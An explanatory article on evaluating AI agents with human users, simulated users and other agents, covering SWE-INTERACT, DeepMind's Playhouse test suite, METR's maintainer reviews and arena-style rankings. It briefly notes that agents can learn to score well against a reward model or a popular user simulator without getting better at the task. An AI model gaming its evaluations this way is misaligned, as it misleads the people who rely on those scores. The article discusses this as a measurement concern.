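# Evaluating AI agents with human feedback, human collaborators and other agents

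## What changes when an evaluation includes a partner

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, usually through tools or in a simulated world, to complete a task. Evaluators usually give the agent a task, leave it to work alone and check the result. Most well-known benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method) for coding agents work this way.

In everyday use, people often give an agent a half-formed request, look at the result and ask for changes, or several agents divide a job between them. Researchers have therefore built evaluations that include a partner, which can be a person, another agent, or a user simulator (a language model instructed to play the user). Adding a partner changes what the agent has to do and what its score means.

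### One coding request, scored two ways

Open Library, an online catalogue of books, imports author records from other sources. When its software matches authors only by name and dates, it misses matches and creates duplicates. In one task from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems from real software projects, an agent must fix this. In the ordinary form of the test, the agent gets the whole specification at the start. The code must match authors on Open Library's own key first, then on outside identifiers, and only then on name and dates. It must also merge new identifiers into the matched record and report an error if identifiers conflict. The agent works alone and submits its code, and hidden tests determine whether the task counts as solved or unsolved.

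*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) adds a simulated user to the same task. The user, written to behave like a busy senior developer, opens with a few offhand lines about missed matches and duplicates. The agent proposes a plan, the user approves it with little scrutiny, and the agent starts coding. After each version, the user looks at the files and names one thing that is wrong, until it has nothing left to ask for. The same hidden tests then determine whether the final code is correct.

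The full record of such a session is called its trajectory. It consists of the messages, the agent's actions, the tool results, the file changes, and the outcome, which here is the submitted code. A solo run also produces a trajectory, but one without a partner's reactions to the agent.

Given the same vague opening request, a few lines about author imports, GPT 5.5 wrote a plan that covered 96 of the 100 points on a checklist of the task's requirements, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's plan covered 19. Across all 75 tasks in the study, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% alone and 26.7% with the simulated user, and GPT 5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell only from 21.3% to 18.8%, so Opus's lead over Sonnet shrank from about 29 percentage points to about 8.

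The agents are responsible for only part of the drop. Raghavendra and colleagues had a model label the causes of failure in 287 failed trajectories. Technical bugs and forgotten requirements, which are the agent's errors, each made up about a third of the labels. But about 12% of the labels marked cases in which the simulator never mentioned a requirement that the tests checked, so the agent was penalized for its partner's omission.

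Hidden tests also do not check whether a solution suits the person who asked for it. For example, an analyst may lack permission to change a database's structure, or a shop owner may be unable to install software. *PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) turns such circumstances into explicit requirements, reveals them during the session, and checks them separately from the correctness of the code. The best model tested, GPT-6 Astra, produced correct code that also met the user's requirements on 48 of 100 tasks. The tasks were meant to be ones that a reference agent could solve alone but failed once the user's requirements applied, so this result does not estimate how often agents disappoint ordinary users.

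### What counts as interaction

A more general account comes from Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*. They describe any evaluation as a mapping,

*E*: *X* → *Y*,

where *X* is the evidence that the evaluator accepts, *Y* is the set of possible judgements (a score, a ranking, a pass or fail, a written diagnosis), and *E* is the procedure that leads from one to the other. In the solo version of the Open Library task, *X* is the submitted code, *Y* is pass or fail, and *E* runs the tests.

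Interaction changes *X* because the evidence grows from a final product to a trajectory. It changes *E* because someone has to decide which features of the trajectory matter, such as whether the agent asked before guessing, whether the final version still met a requirement from the second message, and how much correcting the user had to do. An evaluator can also ignore these features. The headline score in SWE-INTERACT still depends only on the final code, so the user changes the conditions of the work without changing what earns credit.

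Xuan and colleagues call a setting interactive if it meets three conditions: the system acts in a loop with something outside itself (tools, an environment, users or other agents), what it meets next depends at least partly on what it did before, and that dependence matters for judging the system. An exchange with many turns does not qualify if a tester writes the messages in advance and sends them whatever the agent replies. A tool call also does not qualify if it serves only as hidden computation, such as using a calculator on the way to a final answer, because it changes neither the agent's surroundings nor the evidence. The same applies to a model that reasons at length or criticises its own draft. One short tool call can qualify if its result alters what the agent faces next.

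They then sort interactive evaluations along two axes. The first is the kind of trajectory used as evidence, which may involve tools and environments, users, other agents, or hybrid systems that mix these and persist over time. The second is how an evaluator judges the trajectory, which may be by task success, the quality and efficiency of the process, recovery from errors and robustness to disruption, or safety and social competence.

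Xuan and colleagues placed existing benchmarks on this grid and found that many measure task success but very few measure recovery or robustness. Many designers record whole trajectories but score only the final result. Xuan and colleagues covered only a selection of influential benchmarks, so their findings don't establish that most designers do this.

Xuan and colleagues recommend reporting outcome, process and risk as separate numbers, and basing the process measures on things an outsider can check. A reasonable argument for scoring only the outcome is that everyone can agree on whether the task got done, while any measure of a "good process" relies on somebody's opinion of how to work. Their reply, which seems right, is that scoring only the outcome also relies on an opinion, namely that all successful trajectories are equally good.

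*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) scores the final code and separately counts the user's corrections, with each explicit correction worth 1 and each softer nudge worth 0.2. The count distinguishes between agents that finish with similar code after very different amounts of help. Across the seven models tested, the average count fell as the share of solved tasks rose (a correlation of −0.92), so the count adds little to a ranking of models. It is useful for describing how much correction the user had to give to get a particular success.

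### Partner, record and judge

Every method of this kind rests on three choices: who the partner is, what the evaluator records, and who or what judges.

What the partner may do matters more than who the partner is. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that combine people and agents, groups human contributions into information, feedback and control. A user gives information by supplying a missing password, gives feedback by rejecting a draft, and takes control by stopping the agent before it deletes something. An evaluation whose partner can only answer questions tests a narrower skill than one whose partner can inspect the work and object to it.

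Evaluators can later judge only what they recorded. If they keep only the final files, nobody can find out whether the agent ignored a warning while working.

The partner and the judge can be the same person, as when users rate the agent they have just worked with, or they can be separate. In SWE-INTERACT, the simulated user's approval ends the session but does not affect the score. Judges also differ in what they detect. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) points out that researchers have treated a benchmark's built-in score, a model judge's verdict and automatic checks of the trajectory as interchangeable measures of success. In a customer-service task, handling the request, following the company's policy and making the right final commitment are separate achievements, and a judge may detect some of them much better than others.

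Human reviewers can reject work that passes automatic tests. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by the AI evaluation organisation METR, four maintainers (the people who decide which changes enter a software project) reviewed 296 patches written by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. After adjusting for inconsistency among the reviewers, METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. Some patches had poor style, while others broke other code or did not fix the problem. The agents had no chance to see the reviews and revise their patches, so METR does not treat the result as a limit on what they can do.

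| Work | Partner during the task | What the judge sees | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raghavendra and colleagues | User simulator in the role of a terse senior developer | Final code | The original task's tests and marking scheme |
| Wu and colleagues | User simulator tied to one recorded session | Final code; the user's messages, counted separately | A language model with a fixed marking scheme |
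| Wang and colleagues | User simulator with a profile and preset requirements | Final code; the agent's replies and, for some tasks, its file changes | Tests for the code; rules or model judges for the user's requirements |
| METR | None | Final code | Human maintainers |

### Realistic partners and repeatable partners

A real user is the most realistic partner available, but a session with one can't be repeated exactly. People learn from the first session, get tired, and word the same request differently on another day. If two agents work with two different people, part of the difference in their scores may come from the people.

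Replaying the user's messages from one real session to every new agent holds the partner fixed, but the messages soon stop matching what the agent does. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) gives the example of a user who scolds an agent for committing a code change too early. A new agent that waits properly would receive the same scolding.

Simulators are meant to fall between these extremes, but SWE-WhatIf suggests that giving them more freedom to adapt also makes them more likely to request things the real user didn't want. It compares two simulators. The one from SWE-Together stays close to the recorded messages and sends each one only when the situation calls for it. The one that Kim and colleagues built works from a model of what the user wanted and why, and it can write new replies. They replayed 89 sessions with each simulator, using both an agent told to repeat the actions that the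 real user had objected to and one told to avoid them. A language model then labelled the simulator's faults in the first replay of each session with each agent, which gave 178 replays per simulator. In 96.1% of replays, the SWE-Together simulator had at least one passive turn, in which it accepted whatever the agent had done or told it to carry on because no recorded message fitted. The figure for the freer simulator was 5.6%. But the freer simulator asked for something earlier than the real user had in 33.1% of replays, against 12.9% for the SWE-Together simulator, and requested work that the real user never wanted in 52.2%, against 44.9%.

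Even a repeatable partner affects the scores. Raghavendra and colleagues ran their 75 tasks with two different language models in the role of the user. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the user, the agent GPT 5.5 beat Opus 4.8 by 25.3% to 22.7%. With GPT 5.5 as the user, Opus 4.8 led by 30.7% to 24.0%. These gaps amount to a few tasks, so chance may explain the reversal, but a reader who saw only one of the runs would not have known that the ranking could change. Agents may also learn the habits of a widely used simulator and score well without getting better at working with people.

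Xuan and colleagues see no single best balance between realism and control. They ask designers to state which conditions of real use their evaluations reproduce, which they leave out, and which claims the results can therefore support.

### Validity, reliability and reproducibility

Three terms from the theory of measurement help to say what goes wrong in such cases.

An evaluation is valid if its score reflects the ability it is supposed to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) breaks this into smaller questions. The two most relevant here are whether the test covers the whole ability or only the part that is easy to measure, and whether the score agrees with an outside standard. The maintainers' reviews provide such a standard. Their acceptance rate was on average about 24 percentage points below the automatic pass rate, so passing the tests is weak evidence that a patch is ready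 to use. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that this can happen because the tests in real projects, which grew out of long exchanges between contributors and maintainers, were written to check one particular change. Validity also depends on how the score is used. A solo coding test may be a valid measure of programming from a full specification but a poor measure of helpfulness to a developer with a vague idea.

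Reliability is consistency, or as *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) puts it, "Does the answer survive repetition?" METR measured how far human review falls short of this by mixing in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. Reviewers, who did not know where any patch came from, accepted only 68% of them. They rated the same patches as about 90% of the way to acceptable on average, so much of the inconsistency lay in the final yes-or-no decision. METR adjusts for this by dividing an agent's acceptance rate by the 68% baseline, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%.

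An evaluation is reproducible if another team can run it from its description and get a matching result. A partner makes this harder because there is more to specify, including the available tools, the number of retries, the starting state and the exact model behind a simulated user. Even for simpler tests, shared practices for reporting such details are still new. NIST, the US standards agency, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance that was open for comment until March 2026.

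An evaluation can have one of these qualities without the others. A fixed script is easy to repeat and share, but it gives a misleading score once its messages stop fitting the conversation. Sessions with real users may measure the right ability but produce a different ranking when repeated a month later.

### When to leave the partner out

Interactive tests cost more. In SWE-INTERACT, the average cost of one attempt rose from $2.78 to $9.84 for GPT 5.5 and from $5.09 to $11.80 for Opus 4.8. If only large companies can afford to run an evaluation, few outsiders can check it. Tasks with fixed answers are cheap, comparable across years and easy to rerun, and Xuan and colleagues want to keep them wherever the input and final output provide enough evidence for the claim being tested. A simulated user would mostly add noise to a test of whether a model can prove a theorem or translate a paragraph.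 Solo scores are also useful in interactive research, since researchers could see the drop in SWE-INTERACT only by comparing it with the same tasks done alone.

Some evaluations deliberately leave out a partner to test how an agent works alone. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) describes a chain of 20 programming requests, each in a fresh conversation, on a code base that carries over from one request to the next. The agent submits when it believes the work is done. Nobody tells it whether the hidden tests passed or that more requests will follow. Its earlier mistakes remain in the code and affect its later work, so the setting is interactive in the sense of Xuan and colleagues, even without a partner. The purpose is to learn whether an agent working unattended can tell that its own work is correct, which the evaluation couldn't measure if a user pointed out each fault.

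## Judging agents live and in replayed scenarios

The most direct way to evaluate how an agent works with a partner is to have a person work with it and judge how well it did. DeepMind did this on a large scale in 2022, found that live judgement was slow and hard to interpret, and built an alternative from recorded sessions. The agents from that work are out of date, but people who evaluate game-playing, voice and robot agents still face the same problems and use several of the same solutions.

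### Live judgement in the Playhouse

The Playhouse is a simulated 3D house with furniture and objects that players can move. One player, the setter, gives instructions and asks questions. The other, the solver, follows the instructions and answers the questions. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team trained an agent to play the solver, largely by having it imitate recordings of human players. The team describes its methods in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022). In a live evaluation, a person played the setter for five minutes and judged whether the agent succeeded.

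Setters could ask for anything, or improvise on a prompt such as "Ask the other player to bring you something". Nobody had to define success in advance, which is hard even for simple requests. To check automatically whether an agent has lifted something, for example, a programmer must decide how high each kind of object has to go.

The team treated live judgement as its gold standard, but evaluating one version of one agent took more than 180 hours of human play, spread over about 2,200 episodes with an average of 3.5 instructions each. Live judgement also required the agent to respond in real time. The team's best agent was too large to do so, so people could not test it live.

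The scores were also hard to interpret. Different people scored the same agent differently, and so did the same person in different sessions. More episodes can average out this noise. The team also found that people gave somewhat easier instructions to less competent agents, a bias that more episodes don't correct.

This could even reverse a ranking, as an invented example shows. Suppose that agent A completes 90% of easy requests and 60% of hard ones, while agent B completes 80% and 40%. If 80% of the requests setters give A are hard and 80% of those they give B are easy, A scores 66% and B scores 72%, even though A is better at both kinds. The team described the real shift as subtle and did not estimate its size, so there is no reason to think that it reversed rankings in the Playhouse. The shift would tend to make weak agents look closer to strong ones than they are.

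### The Standardised Test Suite

The team already had two measures that took fewer resources. The first was log probability, which measures how well an agent predicts what a human player did next in a recording. It gives every moment equal weight, although most moments involve doing nothing and a single grasp may decide whether the task succeeds. The second was a set of scripted tasks, for which researchers wrote the instructions and a program detected success.

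The Standardised Test Suite was meant to be nearly as cheap as these but closer to live judgement. It works as follows:

1. **Choose scenarios.** The team picked 16 categories of request, such as lifting an object or answering a question about the room, and found ten examples of each in a month of recordings of two people playing together. It included easy and hard examples and used none of them for training.
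2. **Replay the context.** The Playhouse reproduces the recording up to a chosen moment, for instance just after the setter has given the instruction. The agent receives what the human solver saw, and the software forces it to repeat the human's actions.
3. **Hand over control.** The agent then acts freely for a fixed time. The team calls the result a continuation.
4. **Repeat.** Agents choose their actions partly at random, so each one gets ten continuations per scenario, or 1,600 in total.
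5. **Mark success or failure.** Annotators watch the videos and place one marker at the first moment when the agent succeeds or fails.
6. **Rank.** An agent's score is the percentage of its continuations that succeed.

In one scenario, the setter says "touch the candle which is right of yellow candle with pillow". A successful agent picks up the pillow and touches the correct candle with it. In a failed continuation, the agent picks up the yellow candle and touches it to a cushion.

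Every agent faces the same requests, so people can't give a weak agent easier ones. The team compared each measure with live evaluation using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two methods rank the agents in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.81 for the Test Suite, 0.64 for scripted tasks and 0.46 for log probabilities. The Test Suite also took less than a sixth of the human hours that live evaluation did, since skimming a recording is quicker than thinking up a request and waiting for the agent to carry it out. The team could evaluate 5.5 times as many agents per month with 25% fewer annotators.

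The correlation of 0.81 comes from variants of a single agent that differed in size, training data and other details, including one variant without vision. A test that ranks these variants well could still misjudge an agent built differently. The team also points out that designers can select scenarios to raise the correlation. They would then need to recheck the suite with agents that weren't used in the selection.

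On reference episodes with known answers, annotators had a balanced accuracy of close to 90%, a measure that gives successes and failures equal weight. Their mistakes matter more when the Suite is used to compare agents with people. Human players scored only about 73% on average, although experts could get close to 100%. The team reviewed 100 human episodes that annotators had marked as failures and attributed 59 to the players, including 25 in which the player did not attempt the task. Of the other 41, 11 were clear annotator mistakes, 15 were very strict judgments and 15 were ambiguous cases. The average human score that agents are compared with therefore reflects some inattentive play and some overly harsh grading.

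Scores by category are often more informative than the total. The agent without vision did reasonably well on questions, probably because many have only a few plausible answers, but it failed almost every instruction that required it to act.

### What replay leaves out

In a continuation, the setter stands still and says nothing, because the setter's recorded actions would soon stop fitting the situation, as in any fixed replay. If the agent asks which of two balls the setter meant, it gets no answer. It also can't hand the setter an object, although "Ask the other player to hand you something" was one of the prompts in live sessions. The Suite therefore tests whether an agent can carry out a request in a room that changes, but not whether it can work out with someone what the request means.

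The team suggested cutting a long conversation into several scenarios, each testing only the agent's next reply. But each scenario would start from a conversation that a human solver had kept on track, and an agent on its own might never have reached that point. Another suggestion was to have a trained agent play the setter.

Replay also requires restoring the environment to the exact state it was in during the recording, which the team expected to be infeasible outside simulations.

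### Feedback on particular moments

Judging a whole episode as a success or failure gives little guidance on what the agent should do differently. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the same team had raters watch recordings of Playhouse sessions and mark the moments when the solver made progress towards the setter's goal or moved away from it. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on a shelf in the bedroom, raters marked picking up the duck as positive and wandering into another room as negative. The team collected about 5.1 million marks on some 365,000 episodes.

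The team then trained a reward model, a network that predicts human judgements and can stand in for them during training. Reward models often learn from people's choices between two attempts at a task, but two free-form Playhouse sessions have too little in common for such a choice to mean much. The team instead compared moments within one session. The model assigns a utility *U* to everything that has happened up to a given time. If a rater placed only positive marks between an earlier time *t*₁ and a later time *t*₂, the model learns to make this probability high:

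P(*t*₂ preferred to *t*₁) = σ(*U*(*t*₂) − *U*(*t*₁)).

σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If all the marks in between are negative, the model learns the opposite preference. During training, the agent's reward at each step is the change in *U*, so it earns reward for actions that raters would probably have marked as progress.

To train the agent, the team again replayed recordings of setters, this time for whole episodes, while the agent acted freely. Raters were instructed to count a relevant clarifying question as progress, but a replayed setter could not answer one.

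The team then tested the trained agent with people in live five-minute sessions. The agent succeeded 89% of the time, which was 92% or 93% of the human rate (the paper gives both figures), and did significantly better than an agent trained only by imitation. The live test was important because an agent can learn to score well with a reward model without getting better at the task. Agents trained directly on the scripted tasks did well on them but struggled with people.

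The team acknowledges that raters notice immediate progress more easily than preparation for a later step. An agent trained on the raters' marks may avoid an action that usually looks like a mistake, even when it is the only way to reach the goal.

An experiment in the appendix of the follow-up paper suggests that live sessions can miss differences between agents. The team compared an agent trained with replayed human setters to one trained with artificial setters that imitated people. The two scored about the same in live sessions and on the original, easier replayed scenarios. But the agent trained with artificial setters did significantly worse on 162 scenarios taken from sessions in which the team had asked people to challenge the agent. People in the live sessions seem not to have asked for enough difficult things to reveal the difference. The live result may still be the right one for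 judging how an agent copes with typical requests, but an evaluator would learn more about its limits from the hard replayed scenarios.

### Giving every agent the same request

Later live evaluations often fix the task before the agents start, so that people cannot give weaker agents easier work. *IDAT* (Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024) did this for agents that build structures in a Minecraft-like world. Each participant worked with two unnamed agents in random order, with the same starting blocks and target, and then said which was better.

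The three agents in this test also had offline scores, based on how closely their finished blocks matched the target. The agent with the highest offline score, 0.254, also won most often in live comparisons, with 17 wins out of 30. The other two ranked in the opposite order live, as the agent that scored 0.178 offline won 13 of 32 and the one that scored 0.150 won 15 of 28. With only 45 comparisons, this reversal may be due to chance. Participants' comments were more informative than their votes. None of the agents met expectations, and people complained that the agents responded poorly to commands, placed blocks imprecisely and did not follow instructions. The offline score could not distinguish between these faults, and it gave no credit for a correct structure built slightly off its intended position.

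*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to physical robots but lets the evaluator choose the task. An evaluator at one of seven institutions arranges some objects in front of a robot arm and writes an instruction. The arm attempts it twice, each time controlled by a different policy (the program that chooses the robot's movements), and the evaluator does not know which policies they are. Evaluators who have watched robots fail repeatedly may choose easier tasks, but both policies get the same task, so neither gains an advantage. Atreya and colleagues count it as a benefit that tasks can get harder as robots improve. However, average scores would be hard to compare from one year to the next, because the later tasks may be harder.

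The evaluators gave each attempt a progress score from 0 to 100, said which policy they preferred, and explained why. They regularly gave both attempts the same progress score but preferred one, for example because the robot moved more quickly or confidently. A success rate like the one in the Playhouse would not have captured these preferences. To check the rankings from these votes, evaluators also ran the remaining five policies on each task, for a total of 4,284 runs on 612 tasks.

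In a game, the rules can keep the task the same for every agent. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) had people play the cooperative cooking game Overcooked with several AI partners. The researchers hid which partner was which, varied the order of partners between participants, and asked for a rating of the teamwork from 1 to 7 after each episode. A player can't ask a weak partner for something easier, but can still do more of the cooking, which would also hide the partner's weakness. Logs of each player's actions help detect this.

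### When the result and the partnership come apart

People who rate an agent live usually know how the task turned out, which may influence their ratings. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), participants played 21 games of chess with an AI teammate. Those who won gave it an average trust score of 3.36, compared with 2.44 for those who lost or drew. Part of the gap may reflect how well the AI played, since a better teammate makes winning more likely, but ratings collected after the game can't show how much.

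Sometimes the ratings and the results agree. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), 66 people each played with three AI partners, rated each one after playing, and then ranked them. Forty-eight people gave first place to the partner with the highest average team score, which was 476 points, compared with 370 and 356 for the others.

*MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026) describes a case in which win rate alone would have been a misleading measure of how well a human and AI agents worked together. The lead developer of a team combat game played three games alongside four AI agents, and the team won two. The researchers still judged the partnership a failure, because the margins were within the range that the agents had already achieved without human help, while the developer had beaten the same kind of agent 21–4, 20–8 and 21–1 when controlling all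 five characters alone. One expert and three games are too few for a general conclusion.

### Voice agents

Live testing is especially useful for voice agents because timing matters so much. An agent can give a good answer and still interrupt somebody who had only paused to think. In *Talking Turns* (2025), people talked live with spoken dialogue systems, and the researchers analysed the recordings afterwards. The judging was therefore offline, as it was when the Playhouse raters marked moments. The participants were mainly the researchers and their colleagues, who may have spoken to the systems differently from ordinary users.

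Tests without a live partner seem to be poor substitutes for live evaluation of audio models too. *Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models* (2025) compared a ranking based on users' preferences after live interaction with the rankings from 20 static benchmarks, and none of the 20 gave the same order. Their distances from the user ranking, where 0 means identical, ranged from 0.20, for a benchmark that tests whether a model can guess a speaker's age, to 0.56.

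Researchers can also record people using agents outside a test. *Everything Counts* (2025) analyses recordings of people using OpenAI's voice mode at home while they played cards or read the newspaper. It notes that the most widely used agents at the time relied on silence to tell when a user had finished speaking. Such an agent can mistake a pause for the end of a turn, and people who are busy with something else may pause often.

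Real speech is still uncommon in tests of whether a voice agent completes a task. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (Negi, Rawat and Jain, 2026) reviewed 21 such benchmarks and found that 5 used real human speech, while 11 used a simulated partner or environment. The paper proposes playing recorded spoken requests to agents and then checking what the agents actually changed. This would apply the Test Suite's method to voice, but it would have the same main limitation, since a recorded caller can't respond to a question or an interruption.

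### What survives of the Test Suite

The closest current match is *RoboDojo* (2026), which tests physical robots. Evaluators restore a saved arrangement of objects before each trial and run ten trials per task. Three people then score each recording without knowing which policy it shows, and they give partial credit for completed steps. This partly achieves the resetting that DeepMind's team had thought infeasible outside simulation, but it restores only the start of a task, and there is no recorded conversation to resume and no human partner. RoboDojo also tests submitted policies on hidden arrangements, to catch any that developers have tuned to the public ones.

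DeepMind's later work continued to use recordings but relied less on live judgement. *SIMA 2* (2025) presents an agent that plays commercial video games by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. Its tasks start from fixed game states. Where a program can't detect success, five people independently rate each video. In the Playhouse, which is still one of the test environments, a program now detects success from the state of the simulation. Live instruction appears only as a demonstration, in which a person guided the agent through the first 15 to 20 minutes of an unfamiliar game, and the team gave no success rate for it. Pairing a setter with a solver is now mainly a way to collect training data from two people.

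The 2022 team also hoped to replace its annotators with trained models. *PlaySuite* (2026) tests this idea by having six people and several models each rate agents' progress on a five-level scale in 60 videos of gameplay. Two people agreed to within one level in 93.0% of comparisons, and the best model agreed this closely with individual people in 91.6%. But another model reached only 77.3%, so evaluators need to check the particular model they use. Agreement to within one level is also a lenient standard, because two people choosing levels at random would meet it about half the time.

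Handing over control partway through a recorded session is now also used with software agents. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) re-runs an agent's recorded commands one at a time and checks after each that the output and the changed files match the recording. It then lets the agent continue many times from the same point to find the step at which the run went wrong. A single continuation could not show this, because the agent might fail or recover by luck.

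Other evaluations replace the silent setter with a user simulator. *SecondChance* (2026) restores a session to the moment just after an agent's error and lets the agent try to recover while a simulated user responds to it. *HODAgent* (2026) tests a humanoid robot in simulation with a simulated user who has a fixed personality and goals and can interrupt the robot mid-task. The robot passes only if it completes the task and treats the user appropriately. These designs bring back the dialogue that the Test Suite had to leave out, but their scores depend on how closely the simulated user behaves like a person.

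## Ranking agents by blind human comparisons

Blind votes like those in RoboArena can rank many agents. Two anonymous agents do the same task, and a person picks the better run without having to score either one. A statistical model then combines the votes into ratings.

### BASALT and tasks without a programmable reward

The MineRL BASALT competition, first held in 2021, used this method for agents in Minecraft, a video game in which players explore and build. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild et al., 2021) describes four tasks: find a cave; make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it; build a pen beside a village house and lead a pair of animals into it; and build a new house in the style of the village without damaging anything. Because it is hard to write a program that recognises a scenic picture or a matching house, entrants got a description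 in English and recordings of human players, but no reward function.

The organisers showed paid raters videos of two agents at a time and asked which had done the task better. Shah and colleagues put the cost at about $100 per submission, so they reserved these ratings for the final ranking. During the competition, a public leaderboard used comparisons by entrants and volunteers.

The organisers computed the scores with TrueSkill, a rating system from 2006. It describes each agent's skill as a bell curve with a mean μ, the best estimate of the skill, and a standard deviation *s*, the uncertainty about it. Leaving draws aside, the predicted chance that agent A beats agent B is

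P(A beats B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(2*c*² + *s*(A)² + *s*(B)²) ).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives 0.5 when the two means are equal, and *c* measures how much an agent's performance varies from one match to the next. After each match, the winner's mean rises and the loser's falls. Both change more when the result is surprising, and the uncertainty about both usually shrinks.

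Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that the organisers needed thousands of comparisons to get a reasonably stable ranking. Even then, the organisers thought a rerun might reorder the top three teams, whose average scores were 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55. The fourth team was far behind at 0.05. The winner, KAIROS, came first because it scored 2.81 on the waterfall task; its scores on the other three tasks were between −0.23 and 0.15. The public leaderboard had too few votes to be reliable, and its order was completely different from the final one.

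These scores describe an agent only in relation to others in the same pool, so scores from different years are hard to compare. Including people as competitors gives the scale a reference point. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) contains the comparisons from the 2022 competition, which covered two human experts as well as the agents. The experts scored 2.43 and 2.17, and the best agent scored 0.73. The 65 workers spent a total of 273 hours on 3,049 comparisons, or a little over five minutes per comparison, including writing a reason and answering several follow-up questions.

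### From votes to ratings

Most newer sites of this kind, known as arenas, use the Bradley–Terry model, following Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous chatbots. (Agent Arena, despite its name, does not use pairwise votes.) The model gives each agent a strength β and assumes that

P(A beats B) = *e*^β(A) / (*e*^β(A) + *e*^β(B)).

A computer then searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, usually counting a tie as half a win for each agent. Because it fits all the votes at once, a win over a strong agent counts more than a win over a weak one, and two agents' ratings can be compared even if no one voted on them head to head.

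Arenas usually convert strengths to the scale familiar from chess, with *R* = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × β. The formula then becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*(B) − *R*(A)) / 400)),

so a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Kovuru and Jannu (2026), in *CoArena*, give an example with agent A at 1140 and agent B at 1050. The lead is 90 points, 10^(−90/400) is about 0.60, and 1/1.60 is about 0.63. A should therefore win about 63% of its votes against B. In their direct meetings A won 12, lost 8 and tied 4, which is a score of 58%, but the rating also takes account of how both agents did against three others.

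The votes behind this example are not real. CoArena is a working site, but Kovuru and Jannu, who work for the lab that runs it, made up the 211 votes to demonstrate the calculation. The resulting leaderboard shows how the method works and nothing about any actual agent:

| Agent | Rating | 95% interval | Rank band |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1140 | 1073 to 1206 | 1 to 2 |
| B | 1050 | 988 to 1111 | 1 to 3 |
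| C | 992 | 931 to 1053 | 2 to 4 |
| D | 941 | 877 to 1005 | 3 to 5 |
| E | 877 | 809 to 945 | 4 to 5 |

A program computes the bands by drawing a random rating for each agent from the bell curve around its estimate, sorting the agents, and repeating this 2,000 times. Each band covers the positions the agent held in the middle 95% of draws. With 80 to 87 votes per agent, the data separate A from D and E, but agents next to each other in the ranking are hard to tell apart.

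One agent can be better than another even when their intervals overlap. A's interval overlaps B's, yet A came first in 97.3% of the draws. An interval for the difference between two ratings shows more directly whether the agents differ. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports one from real votes in an arena where people compare data analyses. Claude Opus 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 133 points, with an interval of 73 to 196, so its first place is secure. The agents ranked fifth to eighth were within 43 points of each other and their intervals all overlapped, so a shared band would be more accurate than four separate ranks.

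### Computer Agent Arena

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Agent Arena*, applied the method to agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots and using a mouse and keyboard. A session works as follows:

1. The user picks Windows or Ubuntu and a starting state, such as a desktop with certain files and programs open. The site has more than 600 prepared states, and users can also upload files or choose websites.
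2. The user writes a task.
3. Two randomly chosen agents attempt it at the same time on identical virtual computers, for up to 50 steps each. An agent can stop to ask the user a question.
4. The user watches the two replays side by side, picks a winner or a tie, and marks each run as correct, partially correct or wrong. Only then does the site reveal the agents' names.

Wang and colleagues collected 3,418 votes, about half from visitors to the site and half from paid participants. They removed duplicates, off-topic requests, tasks that needed an online account or a payment, sessions with technical faults, and agents that performed too badly. This left 2,201 votes from 1,058 users on 12 agents.

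Claude Sonnet 4 came first with 1167 points, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet (1140), UI-TARS-1.5 (1092) and OpenAI's Operator (1064). Newer models have since overtaken all of them. Users marked the top two as correct only about 52% of the time. Wang and colleagues state that the top two models' intervals don't overlap, which is surprising for a gap of 27 points and 400 to 500 votes each. In DSArena, intervals for mid-ranked agents with similar numbers of votes extend about 35 points either way. It seems safer to treat the top two models as tied.

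The paper reports "striking ranking reversals" compared with OSWorld and other benchmarks that use fixed tasks. The clearest case is CoAct-1, an agent that can write code and call tools as well as click. It completed 60.1% of tasks on OSWorld-Verified, the best result at the time. In the arena it came only fifth, and users marked 41.8% of its runs as correct. Wang and colleagues found that it did well on technical tasks but often used a tool when clicking would have worked better, and that the resulting errors did not show up in the replay.

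CoAct-1 had only 110 votes, however, and there is little evidence of other reversals between the arena and OSWorld. The paper also compares five agents that appear in both rankings. On the arena's leaderboard, their order differs from OSWorld's only in that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and UI-TARS-1.5 swap second and third place. (The paper's comparison chart contradicts the leaderboard by putting Operator ahead of UI-TARS-1.5 in the arena.) The arena's order differs more from those of two web-browsing benchmarks, on which Operator and UI-TARS-1.5 both beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

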